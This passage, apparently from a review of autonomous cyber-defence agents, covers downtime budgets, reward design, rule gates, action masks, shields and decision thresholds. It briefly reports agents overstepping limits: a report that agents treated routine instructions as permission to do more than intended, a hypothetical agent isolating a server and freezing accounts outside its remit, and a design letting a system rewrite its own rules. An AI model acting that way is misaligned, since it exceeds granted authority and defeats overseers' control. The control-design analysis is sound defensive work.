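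During training, software commonly enforces the downtime budget by deducting points for downtime. The penalty rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. The organisation chooses the limit, and the training process finds the penalty that keeps the agent within it. Managers are more likely to have a view on how many hours of downtime they can tolerate than on how many points to deduct for each hour.

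A budget that limits only average disruption can still allow severe disruption on a single day. An agent that shuts down all 100 machines for an hour on one day in five, and does nothing disruptive on the other four, averages exactly 20 machine-hours a day. It stays within the budget even though the company closes for an hour every working week. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey covering similar methods in robotics, makes the general point that staying within a budget on average doesn't guarantee safety in any single run.

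In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) tested this approach on the fourth CAGE challenge. Each 500-step run had a budget of 50 Restore actions (a stand-in for downtime), 10 responses without visible evidence of an attack, and 20 firewall changes. Silva trained each of the main designs three times, with 200 test runs after each training run.

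Agents that Silva trained on reward alone broke the downtime budget of 50 Restores every time, averaging between 311 and 430. When he added the constraints to one of these designs, its average fell from 355 to 15.5, and it broke the budget in only 0.3% of runs. This improvement was partly due to a separate check that screens the agent's actions as the budget runs low. A more elaborate design averaged 48.2 but went over budget in 13.8% of runs, which again shows that an average within the limit doesn't mean every run is. Silva describes the method as a practical way to enforce budgets and doesn't offer a formal guarantee.

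The contrast is probably less sharp for well-engineered agents. Rice and colleagues count 77 Restore commands a run for KEEP and 37 for H-MARL, far fewer than for Silva's reward-only agents, although neither KEEP nor H-MARL has an explicit downtime budget. H-MARL would meet Silva's limit on average. Explicit budgets are still useful because an organisation can check them instead of relying on good engineering to limit downtime.

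A limit can also apply at every moment. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) considers a service that runs as identical copies on several machines. Its controllers minimise cost while keeping the service's average availability above a floor and allowing at most *k* machines to be in recovery at once. To keep working correctly with up to *f* machines compromised or crashed, the service needs at least 2*f* + 1 + *k* machines, or four when *f* and *k* are both 1. The controllers then cannot restore all four at once, whatever attack is forecast. In tests against ten types of intrusion on an emulated network, the design achieved higher availability at lower cost than existing systems of its kind. But it relies on spare copies, and many organisations have only one copy of the server they most need.

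Attackers can exploit an absolute daily cap, which works more like the rules in the next section. If they provoke enough false alarms in the morning to use up the day's 20 machine-hours, the agent has none left for the real attack in the afternoon.

### How rewards change what agents do

Bates and colleagues ran the most thorough experiments so far on how the choice of reward affects defensive agents. They used the Yawning Titan simulator to model networks of 2 to 50 machines connected in a line. The attacker enters at one end and attacks on 90% of steps, and its attacks always succeed. The agent can scan the network, restore a machine or place a decoy. The researchers trained 25 agents for each combination of reward, network size and order of play, and tested each agent in 1,000 runs of 100 steps.

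They needed a common measure to compare agents with different rewards, so they counted compromised machines. The count includes machines that the agent cleaned before the end of the step, which the usual scoring misses. They repeated the experiment in MiniCAGE, a corrected version of the second CAGE challenge, with the rewards adapted to its network.

| Reward in Yawning Titan | Average machines compromised, Yawning Titan | Average for the equivalent reward, MiniCAGE |
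|---|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| +1 if none is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 | not tested |
| −1 for each compromised machine, plus prices for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 |
| −1 only if all machines are compromised | 10.29 | 2.77 |

The two rewards for a clean network did best in both simulators. In Yawning Titan they did much better than the detailed reward, which includes penalties for actions, but in MiniCAGE, where the detailed reward is the contest's formula, the gap was small. A penalty only for total defeat did worst. Bates and colleagues explain that an agent rarely receives this penalty as it improves, so it has little left to learn from.

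An agent can also earn a clean-network reward too rarely to learn much from it. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) describes an earlier and simpler version of the experiment. In one setup, the agent moved before the attacker and had no decoys, so the network could end a step clean only if the attacker happened to be idle. With 50 machines, agents trained on the clean-network reward averaged 12.7 compromised machines, against 8.3 for agents that lost a point for each compromised machine.

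Counting compromised machines also hides large differences in behaviour. In MiniCAGE, agents with the clean-network reward restored machines 66 times per run, and 63 of those were users' computers. Agents with the contest's formula restored machines 86 times per run, mostly enterprise servers, as its penalties would suggest. The clean-network agents were far better at keeping the attacker out of important machines. On average, the attacker had full control of an enterprise server 1.3 times per run against them, compared with 21.8 times against the other agents. But the attacker disrupted the operational server more often against the clean-network agents, 0.28 times per run compared with 0.03 against the others.

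Bates and colleagues favour the clean-network agents. They suspect that the others may protect the operational server by sacrificing the enterprise servers, which they consider untenable on a real network. They also think that more tuning might reduce the disruptions. The experiment can show what each reward leads to, but the choice of agent depends on what the owner values. For example, a factory owner who would lose a day's production each time the operational server went down might still choose the agent with the contest's formula.

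The researchers also report that agents with simple rewards used disruptive actions sparingly without being penalised for them. The MiniCAGE results support this only if 66 restores in 100 steps counts as sparing. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, agents with the same reward restored a machine on every one of the 100 steps. This strategy works well in a simulator where restoring a machine inconveniences nobody, but on a real network it would mean rebuilding computers constantly.

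### Objectives in words

Written instructions for an agent built on a language model can include reasons and exceptions that would be awkward in a formula, for instance that the pharmacy matters most on Monday mornings. But if the instructions are loose, the agent has to decide during an attack how many infected desktops are as bad as one offline server, a decision that an engineer writing a reward function has to make before training.

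The agent also has to work out the scope of its instructions. If it is told to secure the finance department's systems, it must decide whether that includes a contractor's laptop or the file server that finance shares with sales. It must also decide whether "secure" allows it to reset the finance director's password during a board meeting. A new analyst would probably ask, but the agent may choose an interpretation itself, and its owner may learn which one from the log.

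A system can easily treat a goal as permission for whatever would achieve it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had intended. An objective stated in words therefore can't replace a list of forbidden actions.

Even a minor instruction can have side effects. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) used language models as defenders in the fourth CAGE challenge. According to Rice and colleagues, the prompt left out the "sleep" action so that the models would stay active. In 101 of the 499 decisions recorded in one run, the agent ordered an analysis even though it could see that it was still setting up a decoy. The simulator discards such orders, so about a fifth of the agent's decisions probably achieved nothing. On a live network, a command that an agent issues only to stay active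 might take effect.

These agents scored about −2,888, according to Silva, while the contest's best learned entry scored −193. They used o1-mini, an early reasoning model, so the score is a poor guide to what current models can do. A more capable model might detect that its extra commands are pointless but would still have to guess whether its owner wanted it to wait.

A hospital could give the agent clearer instructions, such as "Stop malware spreading from the machine where it starts. Keep the ward systems running. If you can't do both, keep the wards running and page the duty manager." This settles one conflict in advance. To find others, the hospital could give the instructions and a dozen past incidents to two managers and the agent, and ask each what they would have done. If the managers disagree with each other, the hospital hasn't yet decided what it wants and can't solve the problem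 by rewording the instructions.

### Who sets the trade

Somebody with the authority to decide what an organisation wants must do so before it can be written into an objective. The security team usually runs the agent, but it is a poor choice to decide alone how much weight to give downtime. It gets the blame for breaches, while outages mostly harm other departments, so it has a reason to give downtime too little weight. A sales director has a reason to give it too much.

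Ali and Fransen describe a framework from the American research organisation MITRE in which high-level goals, such as withstanding and recovering from attacks, link a system to its owner's decisions about risk. More specific objectives then let stakeholders set priorities according to the organisation's missions or business functions. Under this approach, someone responsible for both security and service, such as the chief executive or a risk committee, decides how to trade one against the other. Department heads can estimate what an hour's outage would cost them, and the security team can estimate the harm from a compromise. Engineers can then show the executive what the agent would have done under a proposed price or limit, such as closing the warehouse twice last year.

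That last step matters because people often don't see what their views about risk imply. Chismon's board members would mind a botched defence about as much as an attack, which in effect means penalising an offline machine as heavily as a compromised one. In the example with 100 machines, each would carry a 10-point penalty, and disconnecting a machine would never improve the score unless it also protected others.

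Priorities also change over time. In the fourth CAGE challenge, the simulator signals to the agents when a mission begins and which connections should be open. A company would need to decide who may notify its agent of a change in priorities, such as the start of payroll week. It would also need to secure the channel for these messages, because an attacker who could send one could change what the agent protects.

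If nobody inside the company makes these decisions, the supplier's default settings will stand in for them.

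## Rules: allowed, approved and forbidden actions

An objective leaves an agent free to take any action that scores well. Rules of engagement, a term from the armed forces, narrow that choice. They state which actions the agent may take by itself, which need a person's approval and which it must never take, and in what circumstances.

Premise 3 of the argument for control in advance was that rules can cover the situations that matter. Most of the trouble with rules arises because a company can't list every situation in which its agent might act. It can list every kind of action the agent can take, since there may be only a few dozen.

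### A gate between planning and execution

Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *REGARD*, put the rules in a separate component between the planning and execution steps of the four-step loop. A bad plan then has to get past the rules before it can do any harm. An action goes through the component as follows:

1. The planner sends a proposed action with its source and its target, such as "delete", the address 1.2.3.4 and the web folder "/products".
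2. REGARD compares these details with its stored rules. The rules use text patterns, so one rule can cover a whole group of targets.
3. The matching rule passes the action unchanged, replaces it with a different action or denies it.
4. REGARD sends the result to the component that carries out actions.

To save time, the planner doesn't wait for a reply, so it may detect a denial only when the monitoring step shows that nothing has changed.

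Panigrahi and colleagues describe three classes of action: those the system can take by itself, those that need an operator's confirmation and those it must never take. However, the settings in their rule format are "allow", "deny" and "allow with log", which allows the action and records it for an administrator to study later. None of these makes an action wait for confirmation. An organisation could add this step itself, because a rule can call custom code, but the paper gives no example.

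REGARD denies any action that no rule covers. Any new ability the supplier adds to the planner stays switched off until someone writes a rule to allow it. The researchers consider this safer than listing only what is forbidden, but they admit that it burdens the expert who writes and maintains the rules. For an agent with 20 kinds of action and 15 classes of machine, the expert has 300 combinations to consider, and more if the rules also depend on the time of day.

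When two rules match the same action and disagree, REGARD applies the stricter one. For example, if one rule denies deleting anything in the folder "/users" and another allows deleting "/users/admin", REGARD denies the planner's proposal to delete "/users/admin". A security manager can therefore add a ban without checking whether an older rule cancels it. However, nobody can make an exception by adding a narrower rule. To let the agent delete "/users/admin", the expert has to rewrite the ban on "/users". Many firewalls instead apply the first matching rule in a list, which makes exceptions easy but lets one misplaced rule undo a ban.

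The paper has two case studies with two rules each. On a website, the rules stop the planner from deleting "/products" and from reading a page in the "/admin" folder. On a network, they stop it from connecting to the DNS server and from adding a firewall rule. These examples show how rules are written and matched, but REGARD denies any action that no rule covers, so it would have denied all four actions without any rules. An example of an allowed action would have been more informative, particularly because the published demonstration code produces an output only for denials.

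Panigrahi and colleagues didn't run an attack against the system. They also didn't measure how often the rules block a good response, how often they allow a bad one or how much delay they add. One of their example rules could block a good response, because it stops an agent from adding firewall rules, which is one of the most common ways to block an attacker.

*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule engine for schools and universities, where many people may share one network address and blocking it could cut them all off. The engine routes each alert by severity. The system can contain high-risk activity at once if policy permits, asks an administrator about medium-risk activity, and puts low-risk activity on a watch list. A language model writes an analysis for the administrator but can't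 change the severity, the playbook or the firewall.

In the tests, the engine correctly routed all 30 alerts designed to fall at the boundaries between routes. A run of 100 events produced no duplicate tasks or unintended firewall rules. The tests used simulated alerts in a laboratory, so the results show that the engine follows its rules, but not that the rules suit real attacks.

### Blocking actions inside the agent

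REGARD checks an action after the planner has chosen it. Engineers can also use action masking to remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses. A trained agent typically scores each possible action and converts the scores into probabilities. Masking adds a large negative number to the score of each forbidden action, which reduces its probability to almost zero.

Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, tried this in a simulation of a ship's propulsion and chilled-water controls under attack. At each step, the agent can contain an infected component, remove the infection, restore the component or wait. With advice from a security expert, the researchers wrote five masks:

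- If a component has no alert, the agent can't contain it or remove an infection from it.
- If a component is already contained, the agent can't contain it again.
- If a component isn't contained, the agent can't remove an infection from it or restore it.
- If an action on a component is still in progress, the agent can't order another one there.
- If a critical component is online, the agent can't restore it.

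In the hardest setting, detectors miss an infected component on a quarter of steps, healthy components sometimes raise alerts, and a quarter of the agent's actions fail. For comparison, the researchers wrote a fixed script based on standard incident-handling advice.

| Defender | Average score, hardest setting |
|---|---|
| Agent with no masks | −2.791 |
| Fixed script | −1.895 |
| Agent with masks | −0.743 |
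| Agent trained on gradually harder settings | −0.569 |
| Agent with masks, trained on gradually harder settings | 0.137 |

The masked agent reached its score in under a million training steps, while the unmasked agent was still doing worse after 2.5 million. The script did well in the easier settings, scoring 0.988 and 0.883, but it could not distinguish false alarms from real ones. Combining simple rules with a trained agent worked better here than using either alone.

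Most of these masks remove pointless actions rather than dangerous ones. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) recommends this kind of masking because it makes learning more efficient and keeps the agent's options realistic. The masking could also have prevented the wasted orders that language-model defenders gave in the fourth CAGE challenge.

The ban on containing a component without an alert is different because it is a policy choice. It keeps the agent from disrupting healthy equipment on suspicion alone. But if the detector misses an infection, the agent can't cut off that component even when alerts on surrounding components make the infection likely. The masks raised the score overall, but the experiment didn't test this one separately. Wilson and colleagues leave masks for safety-critical actions to future work. They also warn that an agent trained with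 masks needs them in live use, so somebody has to maintain them for as long as the agent runs.

### Shields that look ahead

A mask of this kind is based only on the system's present state, while a shield also accounts for what an attacker could do next. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed writing a safety rule in formal logic and computing from it which actions are safe. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe.

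Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the computation, which treats defence as a game between the agent and its surroundings. For a network where the defender and the attacker take turns, it goes like this:

1. Mark every state of the network that breaks the rule.
2. Mark every state in which the attacker is about to move and has at least one move to a marked state.
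3. Mark every state in which the defender is about to move and every possible action leads to a marked state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing new to mark.

The shield then allows only actions that lead to unmarked states. If the network starts in an unmarked state, the attacker can never force it to break the rule.

Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, computed a shield for a network of five machines: a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. The attacker starts at the gateway, can spread along the network's links and can knock out machines at most twice. The defender must follow two rules: keep at least three machines running, and never let the database and the backup server both be compromised or knocked out at the same time.

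Suppose one machine is already isolated and the attacker controls two of the other four. Isolating one of those two would leave three machines running, which the rules allow. But the attacker could then disable the other one, leaving only two. So the shield blocks the isolation, even though the isolation itself breaks no rule. The agent could bring the first machine back before isolating another.

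The game has 150,000 states. Of these, 100,000 break a rule, and the attacker can force the defender to break one from another 26,270. The starting state is among the remaining 23,730, so a defender that obeys the shield will never break either rule. The shield leaves the defender an average of 72% of its actions, so it isn't very restrictive.

Hsain and Almuhammadi then trained an attacker and a defender to play against each other within these limits, and tried four variations of the network, the rules or the attacker's powers. A safe defence existed in every version. When they linked nearly all the machines to each other, an average of 22.7% of machines were free of the attacker. When they instead removed one forgotten remote-access link from the original network, the figure was 80.7%. The defender kept both rules in both cases. So a company that wrote only these two rules could have an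 intruder on most of its machines without either rule being broken.

The guarantee also depends on the model. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can't prevent a danger that its model leaves out. In the five-machine game, the result of every action is certain, and the shield has full information about the network. This includes whether a machine is "compromised", meaning that the attacker has access and the defender doesn't know it. The shield uses this status to decide what is safe, but a defender on a real network wouldn't have that information.

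Shields are also harder to compute for larger networks. Each extra machine multiplies the number of states by five, so the same game with the second CAGE challenge's 13 machines would have about 59 billion. The best current methods can handle billions of states, according to Könighofer and colleagues, and engineers can often simplify the model by dropping details that don't affect safety. A company with thousands of machines would have to simplify a great deal, and would probably do better to compute shields for only a few critical servers.

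A softer method changes the odds of an action without forbidding it. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, blend a trained agent's probabilities with those of a second policy that favours an operator's current priorities, such as keeping data confidential:

new probability = (1 − *α*) × agent's probability + *α* × second policy's probability

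When *α* is 0.5, blending an agent that would take an action 40% of the time with a second policy that would never take it produces an agent that takes it 20% of the time. That is far too often for an action that should never happen, so blending suits preferences better than prohibitions. Operators can change priorities during an attack without retraining the agent. In a modified version of the second CAGE challenge, the method worked on networks of 16 to 61 machines, while building the same priorities into the reward failed on the larger networks.

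### An operating domain for cyber defence

Whether an action is acceptable often depends on when the agent takes it and what data the machine holds. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, include both by borrowing an idea from self-driving cars. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. The equivalent for a defensive agent is its operating domain:

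operating domain ⊆ assets × times × data sensitivity × actions

The right-hand side contains every combination of asset class, time period, data sensitivity and action. With four classes, four kinds of period, three levels of sensitivity and six actions, there are 288 combinations. The domain is the subset in which the agent may act by itself. For example, a company could let its agent isolate office desktops at any time but web servers only at night.

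The paper's own example is simpler, with a list of allowed and forbidden values for each dimension.

| Dimension | Agent may act by itself | Agent may not act by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Machines outside live production; test accounts | Access roles for live systems; services that customers use |
| Times | Supervised normal operation; approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases and change freezes |
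| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets |
| Actions | Observe, alert, throttle, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across a whole organisation; change policies that affect several customers |

An extension test can temporarily widen the domain in an emergency. For instance, an agent that normally can't isolate a production server may do so if there is a strong sign of ransomware and a fresh attestation (recent evidence that a system is in a trustworthy state). Kang and colleagues include the test to keep the domain from becoming a static checklist. There is a good case for it, since an agent that can never act on production servers can't protect the machines a company most needs.

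But the limit then depends on the detector it was supposed to guard against. If the detector gives a wrong result with high confidence, the agent gains the power to do more damage. An attacker who can fake the signs of ransomware may be able to cause this deliberately. The attestation doesn't solve this, because trustworthy software can still raise a false alarm.

### The migration that looked like ransomware

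Kang and colleagues apply their framework to two imagined failures. In Scenario A, a company's approved bulk file move changes the names of many files on a critical application server. An agent detects the changes, which look like the work of ransomware encrypting the files. It isolates the server, ends all sessions and freezes the service account, which software uses to log in to other systems. This disrupts a service that customers use.

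The authors conclude that the agent acted outside its operating domain, because the domain never encoded the migration. They mainly blame the company, which didn't give the agent its schedule of changes. This is a reasonable way to assign blame afterwards, but it couldn't have helped the agent hold back. If nobody has entered the migration, an agent that checks the time will find an ordinary working period. The auditors can tell the action was out of bounds only because they know about the migration.

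The rule about assets could have helped, because the example domain keeps the agent from acting by itself on services that customers use, and this server supports one. But mass renaming is also a sign of ransomware, so if there had also been a fresh attestation, the extension test might have lifted the ban.

The paper also classes the account freeze inconsistently. Scenario A treats the agent as one that takes only reversible actions, but elsewhere the paper gives freezing a service account on a critical workload as its example of a high-impact action. A busy security team could make the same mistake. The paper requires two people to approve high-impact actions that affect accounts or customer services, so if the company had classed the freeze as high-impact, the agent would have had to wait for their approval. The isolation alone could still have taken the service down, but the company would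 have had less to repair.

Kang and colleagues suggest three remedies. When the agent has no information about planned changes, it should only give advice. It should need two independent signs of ransomware before containing anything, and it should lose its authority after repeated false alarms on the same kind of critical asset. The second remedy works only if the signs are independent. A bulk migration might cause both mass renaming and a surge in disk activity, so those two should count as one sign. A ransom note or a known malicious program would be better evidence.

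Attackers could exploit the first remedy by cutting off the feed of planned changes, which would limit the agent to giving advice, or, if they knew the date of a migration, by attacking while the agent is holding back. A narrower exception would be safer. The company could tell the agent which account is moving the files, on which server and between which hours, so that renaming by any other account would still trigger a response. Kang and colleagues worked through the scenario on paper, not on a live system, so it is unknown how well any of these remedies would work.

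### Cases that nobody foresaw

Default denial partly answers the usual objection to rules, that nobody can foresee everything. A new kind of attack doesn't give the agent any new powers, so the company needs to foresee only which actions it can tolerate. But default denial wouldn't have stopped the agent in Scenario A, because the agent was already allowed to isolate servers and nobody had considered the circumstances in which it did so. Premise 3 is therefore much more plausible if the rules are meant to limit the damage an agent can do than if they are meant to ensure the right response to every attack.

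Default denial can also block a response the company badly needs. Suppose an attacker spreads malware through the company's backup software. The quickest remedy is to stop that software everywhere, but no rule allows it, so the agent alerts an analyst and waits while the malware spreads.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) offers a partial solution. An accountable person sets an "action envelope" in advance, made up of actions that the organisation can reverse quickly enough for its needs. The agent takes these at machine speed, and people review them later. The agent needs approval for any other action, and can't take it if there is no time to get approval. The organisation therefore accepts that some attacks will succeed that an agent with more freedom might have stopped.

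Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of error happens and how much harm it does. A company could replay its past incidents and count how often the rules would have blocked a response that its analysts later chose, and how often they would have blocked a mistake. Its managers should also be careful about which actions they classify as reversible. An agent can reconnect a pharmacy's server in a minute, but customers may already have left without their medicine.

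Sometimes the rules leave no acceptable action. A hospital might forbid its agent to disconnect ward systems or to leave ransomware connected to patient records. If ransomware reaches a ward system that holds patient records, the agent breaks a rule whatever it does. Könighofer and colleagues note that no shield can exist when there is no safe action, and that the practical solution is to relax the requirements if possible. Trying to compute the shield at least reveals the conflict before an attack. A system like REGARD would probably deny the disconnection and leave the ransomware running, though nobody at the hospital had decided that this was the lesser harm.

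### Permitted actions that add up

An agent's actions can each follow the rules but together have an effect the rules were meant to prevent. Suppose a company has two login servers, so it lets its agent isolate either one. If the agent isolates one and then the other, nobody can log in. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) shows that this is a general weakness of checking an agent's actions one at a time.

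One remedy is to check each action against earlier ones. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the surrounding system keeps a history of the kinds of action the agent has taken, which the agent can't alter. The company lists pairs of actions that mustn't occur together, such as isolating the main login server and isolating the spare.

The paper proves that this is enough to prevent every forbidden outcome if three conditions hold. Each forbidden outcome must require at least one particular pair of actions, the list must include such a pair for each outcome, and the system must check actions one after another. Any sequence that led to a forbidden outcome would then have to contain a listed pair, but the system would have denied whichever action in the pair came second.

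Listing the dangerous combinations of actions is the hard part, because an agent with 50 kinds of action has 1,225 pairs of different kinds to check. An action that is harmless once, such as isolating a desktop, can also do harm when repeated. Isolating 400 desktops closes the office, so the company also needs to limit how many the agent can isolate.

The history in *Bounded Agents* also covers only one session. If one agent isolates the main login server and another isolates the spare, neither history contains both actions. *Local Allow, Global Deny* proves a stronger result for policies about how separate runs relate to each other. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never flags a compliant run will miss every violation of such policies. Agents could share a history, but they would then have to take turns and would lose some of the speed that justified using them.

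A company can also write the rule about the result. Hsain and Almuhammadi, for example, require at least three machines to stay running. The rule "At least one login server must be working" covers every sequence of isolations, whichever agent carries them out, and accounts for servers that the attacker has knocked out. But to apply it, each agent needs to know which servers are working at that moment.

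### Keeping rules up to date

Rules can become wrong without anyone changing them, for example when a test server starts to handle real orders but the rules still let the agent wipe it. Huynh and colleagues deal with one small part of this problem. Their system checks its list of protected addresses when an alert arrives and again just before it acts, so it spares any address that an administrator added in between. This works only if somebody remembers to add the address. People must also write new entries in the system's background information when new kinds of attack appear.

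More frequent reviews would help, as would giving every rule an owner. It also makes sense for permissions to expire automatically and for bans to stay until a person removes them. With default denial, an expired permission stops the agent from taking an action, which is usually safer than leaving an outdated permission in force. An expired ban is more dangerous because a broader permission may then allow the banned action.

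A system could also update its own rules. *Self-Healing by design* (2026) describes three levels of autonomy for systems that repair themselves. At the middle level, several kinds of action need a person's approval. At the highest, the system may change its own configuration, or any rules that people set beforehand, to respond or recover faster. This could keep the rules current, but an agent that can rewrite a rule is no longer bound by it. REGARD instead gives the planner and the executor no access to the interface for editing rules.

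As a compromise, a company could let its agent add bans but not permissions. A new ban would take effect at once, because REGARD applies the stricter rule when two conflict, but a person would have to approve any change that loosened the rules. The agent could then protect the test server as soon as it detected real orders there. But an attacker who knew of this arrangement could try to trick the agent into banning the responses that would stop the attack.

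## Thresholds: when to act, ask or stop

A rule may let an agent isolate laptops, but the agent still has to decide how much evidence of an infection is enough to isolate one. A threshold settles this in advance by setting the value at which the agent must act, ask a person or stop. Premise 4 of the argument for control in advance was that thresholds can sort cases well enough even when the evidence is uncertain.

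A company can set thresholds on at least five quantities. The limits below are only illustrations.

| Quantity | What it measures | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How likely it is that the attack is real | Isolate a laptop above 5% |
| Severity | How much harm the attack could do | Page the duty manager if login servers are at risk |
| Cost | How much harm the response would do | Ask before any action costing over £5,000 |
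| Blast radius | How many machines, accounts or services the agent's actions affect | Keep no more than 100 laptops isolated at once |
| Rate | How quickly the agent acts | Stop after 20 isolations in an hour |

Many products combine confidence and severity into one risk score, which can mislead. An agent might be 95% sure that a laptop has adware and 10% sure that someone is copying the company's password database, but the second is more urgent. Severity can follow fixed rules, as in the system that Huynh and colleagues tested, but confidence usually comes from a statistical model, which is harder to check.

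### When isolation is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a machine is compromised and *L* the loss from an unchecked attack. Isolation prevents a share *e* of that loss and costs *C*, which the company pays whether or not the alarm is real. Leaving the machine online has an expected loss of *pL*. Isolating it has an expected loss of *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, which is smaller when

*p* > *C* / (*eL*).

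If *L* is £50,000 and *e* is 0.8, isolation saves £40,000 when the attack is real.

| Machine | Cost of isolation | Isolate when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | £200 | 0.5% |
| Server | £30,000 | 75% |
| Payments service | £60,000 | 150%, so never |

The agent should leave the payments service online even if it is certain of an attack, because isolation would cost more than it saves. This assumes that *L* is £50,000, but an attack on payments could easily cost more. If *L* is £200,000, the threshold falls to 37.5%. The threshold rises as an attack goes on, because *e* falls. Once isolating the server would prevent only half the loss, its threshold is 120%, so isolation is no longer worthwhile even if the agent is certain of an attack.

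Using one threshold for every action ignores these differences. *AgenticCyber* (2025) describes an agent that blocks addresses or suspends accounts whenever its threat score passes 0.7. With £40,000 at stake, that threshold would suit an action costing £28,000, but it would be far too high for the laptop and slightly too low for the server.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) use a similar formula in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* to decide whether to escalate an alert or close it. They assume that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. They compared this with the usual 50% threshold on a public dataset of network traffic. With one of their two classifiers, the lower threshold reduced missed attacks from 27,400 to 77 but increased false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007.

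The classifier's probabilities were corrected at the same time as the threshold was lowered from 50% to 9%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the threshold's effect. The lower threshold probably accounts for most of the difference, though. The paper gives some of the credit to a safety rule that escalates any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, but those alerts were already above the 9% threshold, so the rule changed nothing.

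### When asking is better

The agent can also ask an analyst. Let *A* be the cost of the analyst's time and *D* the extra loss from waiting if the attack is real. If the analyst always reaches the right answer, asking has an expected loss of

*A* + *p*[*D* + *C* + (1 − *e*)*L*].

Asking is better than isolating at once when *p* is below (*C* − *A*)/(*C* + *D*). Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above *A*/(*eL* − *C* − *D*), if *eL* is greater than *C* + *D*. The table uses £50 for the analyst's time.

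| Machine | Slow attack (waiting costs £5,000) | Fast attack (waiting costs £20,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Ask from 0.14%, isolate from 2.9% | Ask from 0.25%, isolate from 0.74% |
| Server | Ask from 1%, isolate from 86% | Never ask, isolate from 75% |

An analyst is most useful when the response is expensive and the attack is slow. In a fast attack on the server, isolation would save only another £20,000 by the time the analyst answered, which is less than isolation costs. The agent should therefore either isolate the server immediately or leave it online, without asking. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that an analyst might think of a cheaper response, such as blocking a single account.

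Real analysts also make mistakes. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate security alerts, cites operational data showing that analysts under time pressure typically recognise 85–90% of real attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. Analysts also have limited hours, so when the queue is full, each question they are asked delays every other alert. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) therefore sets the threshold for human review according to how many analysts an organisation has.

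### Why most alarms are false

A company's network might produce a million events a day, ten of them malicious. If its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones, it would produce on average 9.9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, so only about 1% of alerts would be real. Expecting nearly every alert to be real because the detector is so good ignores how rare attacks are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

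Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that a detector needs a very low false alarm rate for most of its alarms to be real. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving ten traces among a million log records. Even if a detector caught every trace, only two-thirds of its alarms would be real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. The detection rate matters much less. At the same false alarm rate, a detector that caught only 70% of the malicious records would still be right in 58% of its alarms. Axelsson expected no improvement in later years, because faster computers would record more harmless activity.

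A second check helps, though less than its test results suggest. The agent in *SIR-Bench* recognised 97.1% of 475 real incidents and wrongly passed 85 of 319 false alarms, so 84% of the alerts it passed were real. At the same rates, it would pass about 10 real alerts and 266 false ones at the company each day, so only 3.5% of the alerts it passed would be real. The share is lower because real attacks make up 1% of the company's alerts, compared with 60% of those in the test.

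With a threshold of 0.5%, the laptop rule isolates a machine for every original alert. If each alert is about a different laptop, the agent isolates about 1,000 healthy laptops a day. This is still worthwhile by the formula, because it costs £202,000 and prevents losses of £396,000. But the £200 cost per laptop is realistic only if the help desk can reconnect each one promptly, which it couldn't do for a thousand people. If the average cost rises above £392, the company loses money. It also loses money if all ten malicious events belong to one intrusion, because the formula then counts the same £50,000 loss ten times.

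### Caps on total effect

The company therefore needs a cap on how many actions the agent can take in a given period. If the agent can isolate at most 20 laptops an hour and a faulty detector misleads it for three hours before anyone notices, it isolates at most 60. At £200 each, the damage is at most £12,000. This calculation doesn't use the agent's confidence, so it holds even if every probability the agent assigns is wrong.

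A confidence threshold gives no such guarantee. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company with 200 employees and computer systems modelled on Google's published designs. He set detection thresholds on three simulated periods to allow about ten false alarms a day, then tested them on seven others. His better detectors averaged close to ten a day, but each exceeded ten in two to four of the seven periods.

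A cap can also prevent an agent from containing a fast attack. If a worm infects 200 laptops in ten minutes, an agent capped at 20 can't keep up. One solution is to page an analyst when the agent nears the cap, and let the analyst raise it. Another is to reserve part of the allowance for cases with the strongest evidence, such as a known malicious program on the disk. The reserve also makes it harder for an attacker to use up the allowance with false alarms.

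The agent should also become more selective as it uses up its allowance of isolations. A thousand alerts a day is about 42 an hour, so an agent that isolated every laptop with an alert would use up 20 isolations in half an hour and have none left for later alerts. Servers need a separate limit for each service, because isolating both login servers would take down the login service while using only two isolations.

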